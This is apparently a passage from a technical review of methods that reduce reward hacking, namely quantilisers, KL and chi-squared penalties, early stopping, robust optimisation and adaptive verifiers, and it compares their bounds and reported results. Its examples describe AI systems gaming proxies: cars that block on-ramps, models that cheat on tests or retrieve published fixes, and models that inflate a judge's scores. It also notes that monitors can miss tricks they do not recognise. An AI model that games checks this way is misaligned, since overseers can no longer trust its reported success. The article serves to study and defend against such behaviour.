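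| Assistance games | A fixed reward | The robot has a good model of how people's wishes lead to their behaviour |

The specification gap therefore reappears as a possible error in the assumption, even when the assumption is stated exactly. For example, "People choose what they prefer 95% of the time" is mathematically precise but may be false.

Some of these assumptions are much easier to test than others. The owner of a household robot can watch it do ordinary chores, notice that it has misunderstood the dishes, and have someone correct its model. Designers could test part of QACI by giving a real person a question and a week to answer it. But they can't test whether the search would find the right file among all possible universes, because nobody can run the search. They would have to rely on a guess by the AI system whose goal depends on the answer.

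## What reduces gaming while the objective stays imperfect?

Designers who can't define what people want, or point to it reliably, can still limit the damage from a flawed objective. Most methods do this by keeping the system close to behaviour that people already trust, so somebody has to supply that behaviour first.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

A maximiser takes the plan with the highest score, even if that score comes from an error in the objective. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a less extreme alternative called a *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

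A quantiliser needs a *base policy*, a trusted source of plans. It ranks the plans this policy would produce and picks one at random from the best fraction q. Suppose the designers have recorded 1,000 plans from human cleaners, one of which is to cover the camera. That plan gets the top score, so a maximiser always chooses it. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the best ten, so it covers the camera 10% of the time.

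Picking from the best fraction q makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy.

If covering the camera counts as a harm of 1, the cleaners' expected harm is 0.001, and the choice of q has these effects:

| q | Plans to pick from | Expected harm is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | The best 100 | 0.01 |
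| 0.01 | The best 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | The best one | 1 |

The designers need to know that the base policy rarely does harm, but not which plans are harmful. Experienced cleaners, or a model trained to imitate them, could supply a reasonable base policy for a cleaning robot. There may be no such policy for a task that nobody has done before. A quantiliser also can't choose a plan that its base policy would never produce, so it misses any better solution that people would not have thought of.

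The bound applies to each single choice the quantiliser makes, whether that is one action or a whole plan. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the base policy takes each of them 1% of the time, independently. The base policy then causes the disaster once in a million runs. A quantiliser that picks whole plans with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000 runs. But if it picks each action separately with the same q, and the proxy ranks the harmful action highest at each step, it causes the disaster every time.

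Drawing n answers from a language model and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a similar guarantee. A bad answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, so it is at most n times as likely as in a single draw. With 100 answers, the bound is the same as for q = 0.01.

### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers who train language models on human ratings usually rely on a penalty. They fit a reward model U to the ratings, then look for a policy π that maximises

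E[U(π)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π/π₀) over the answers that π gives. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2022) as evidence for such a limit. In those experiments, performance on the true goal began to fall when the KL divergence grew too large.

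Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out when a penalty of this general kind comes with a guarantee. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true reward is based on everyone's commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars drive as people do. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic flow freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop like this, so the correlation gave no information about what would happen when the cars did.

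The guarantee compares a new policy with the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The *χ² divergence* measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. If μ and μ₀ are each state-action pair's share of visits under the new and reference policies, then χ² = Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1.

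Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the new policy might be worse than the reference policy. If the new policy does anything the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. The designers also need to know r, which is difficult when they can't measure the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the usual KL penalty with one based on χ², because KL rises slowly as a behaviour becomes more unusual. Suppose a new policy keeps the cleaning robot in front of its camera half the time:

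| Share of time there under the reference policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 3.9 | 2,500 |

They also recommend comparing how often the policies visit each state, not just which actions they take there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change in actions but eventually takes patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that a penalty based on actions alone can't give a general guarantee. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ over long conversations or tasks with many steps.

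The researchers tested the penalties in five environments, with five training runs for each setting. These are the median true rewards in four of them, where higher is better:

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
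| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the fifth, a language model, the reference policy scored 16.37 and the unpenalised policy scored 9.16. The χ² penalty raised the score to 16.94, slightly above the 16.81 with the KL penalty.

The penalties prevented the collapse in every case, but in the pandemic simulation they recovered little of the possible improvement. The results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each method, which designers who had only the proxy could not do.

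### When a few errors are enormous

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. They treat the reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true usefulness and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed, some policies have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, so it is no more useful, but it occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error.

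The table shows why the penalty for this is so small. In each row, errors of at least the given size raise the average reward by at least 10. The reference policy makes an error larger than t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

| Size of error | How often the new policy makes one | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
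| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the policy can use larger errors less often and incur almost no KL penalty. With light tails, huge errors are so rare under the reference policy that the penalty stays near 10. χ² has another advantage, shown in its column. If the errors have a finite standard deviation σ, a new policy can't raise the average error by more than σ · √χ².

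To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would overrate. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of over 13. Future reward models might be different. Even for light tails, the paper's proof that true usefulness keeps rising as the penalty weakens assumes that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers think is probably false in practice.

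A bounded reward, such as a pass/fail result from a test suite or proof checker, rules out this failure. But the outcome still depends on the reference policy. Suppose a model solves a hard programming task honestly 1% of the time and passes the tests by cheating 10% of the time. Both kinds of pass earn the same reward, so the best policy under a KL penalty makes both more likely by the same factor. As the penalty weakens, the pass rate approaches 100%, but 91% of the passes are still cheats. A quantiliser that picks among the passing answers does no better. Neither method helps much when the reference policy already cheats more often than it solves the task honestly.

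### Stopping early and planning for the worst

Designers can also stop training before improving the proxy starts to lower the true return. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. A policy's return is linear in its visit counts, so each reward can be treated as a direction in the space of visit counts, and training as movement through that space. If the designers know that the true reward's direction is within 30 degrees of the proxy's, then any movement within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction is at most 90 degrees from the true reward's and can't lower the true return. Training starts out towards the proxy but has to turn when it reaches the limits of the possible visit counts. The designers stop when continuing would mean moving more than 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction.

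In the paper's experiments, this in every case prevented the true return from falling, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Like the correlation r, the angle depends on the true reward, so designers have to estimate or assume it.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep training but plan for the worst. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable of them. This leads to a sharper version of the earlier bound:

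true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the two bounds compare as follows:

| χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The new formula guarantees larger improvements than the old one, but it doesn't certify any additional policies, because both bounds reach zero at the same point, where χ² is about 2.8.

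Liu and colleagues trained both methods five times in each of the same five environments, and report that their own method had better worst-case returns and competitive true returns. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, they also scored the finished policies on 1,000 randomly sampled rewards at each of several levels of correlation. Their method had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels.

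The new method's better worst-case return is not very surprising, since that is what it optimises. The evaluation also leaves out runs in which a policy did something the reference policy never does, and neither bound applies to those runs. Both methods train a network to estimate how unusual each action is. Part of the gain came from training this network more thoroughly, which made the older method more robust too.

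A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designers have listed, such as speed and braking. This makes the worst case more plausible and shows the designers which features the policy neglects. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward included an unlisted feature. In the pandemic simulation, that feature was the political cost of restrictions, which had as much weight as infections.

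*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes a method that reduces a reward when several learned estimates of an action's value differ, or when human raters disagree. The preprint reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, although its "human" raters were simulated. It proves that training settles on a single solution, but not that the solution is good. The method also assumes that errors are larger where disagreement is larger. If a robot hand hovers in front of an object and every judge mistakes this for a successful grasp, there is no disagreement and the method leaves the reward unchanged.

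### Penalising the exploits that designers know about

If the designers know every way to game a proxy, they can penalise each one. Osei does this for the two exploits in the cleaning gridworld. Counting one unit of cost for each piece of dirt covered, and one if the robot is still carrying dirt at the end, gives an exact identity:

proxy gain = deliveries + cost.

If a hard limit caps the cost at K, the number of deliveries is at least the proxy gain minus K in every run, not just on average. Osei proves this but trained the agent with a penalty of two points of reward per unit of cost instead of a hard limit. That agent stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, while the agent trained on the proxy alone delivered none.

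The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. These demonstrations seem to have been essential, because when an earlier version of the program accidentally overwrote them during training, the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised one.

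The identity also holds only because the gridworld allows no other exploits. If the robot could push dirt under a cupboard, the proxy would rise without any delivery or cost, and the guarantee would fail. Laidlaw and colleagues object more generally that constraints just move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints.

### Verifiers that change with the model

In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen language models argues that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models improve. They say a good verifier has to be practical to run at the scale of training, reflect what users want, and hold up when a model optimises against it. Unit tests are easy to run at that scale and fairly robust, but they cover little of what users want. Language models used as judges cover more, but stronger models learn to exploit them. Human experts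 judge accurately what users want and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them.

The team's main experiment involved repairing real software. They had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the internet where a task didn't need it. Even so, 4% of runs retrieved some trace of the published solution, and 72% of these passed the tests, compared with 60% of runs overall. The team then added a monitor that checks each run's commands, network use and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and penalises any match. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer searches recent runs for new tricks and adds the recurring ones to the list.

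| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspicious pattern | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a suspicious pattern | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model did worse on the tests alone, but it passed far more tasks without a detected shortcut. The same monitor set the penalty and counted the shortcuts, so a pass that used a trick it can't recognise was counted as honest. METR's warning about training against a monitor applies here, and an independent check would make the result more convincing. The comparison also has no version with a frozen list, so it doesn't show how much the updates contributed.

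For web pages, the team compared static judges, which scored code and screenshots, with an interactive judge, which scored recordings of the page being used in a browser. Models trained with the static judges learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

Giving an AI judge more detailed rules did not always help. One team tested five versions of the instructions for a judge of large programs, each on the same 104 tasks. The share of tasks on which the judge chose the program that did best on hidden tests rose from 57.9% with the first version to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% with the fifth, which had the most detailed rules.

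These experiments show that particular verifiers failed and that better ones helped. *The Verification Horizon* relies partly on theory for the claim about every fixed reward function. It cites Skalse and colleagues to support the view that hacking is inevitable when a model keeps optimising an imperfect objective. But their theorem doesn't show that training will find a harmful change of policy, and the methods above are meant to keep training away from such changes.

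The paper also cites Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But a verifier doesn't have to decide every case, because it can reject any program that comes without a proof. The full contract for sorting a list, for example, gets no easier to game as models improve. Lean's developers had to repair the kernel after the bugs of 2026, but they didn't have to change what counts as a proof.

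The Qwen team's argument therefore counts against formal objectives only when they are fixed and incomplete. That still covers most of the work they study. They point out that what a software repair should do may depend on private discussions, a project's conventions or its maintainers' expectations, and nobody has written a complete contract for that. Developers can make such an objective exact at any given time, then revise it when a model exposes an omission. This is practical while a model is practising on copies of old software, where an exploit does little harm. It is much less practical for a deployed system, where a new exploit may do harm the first time it is used.
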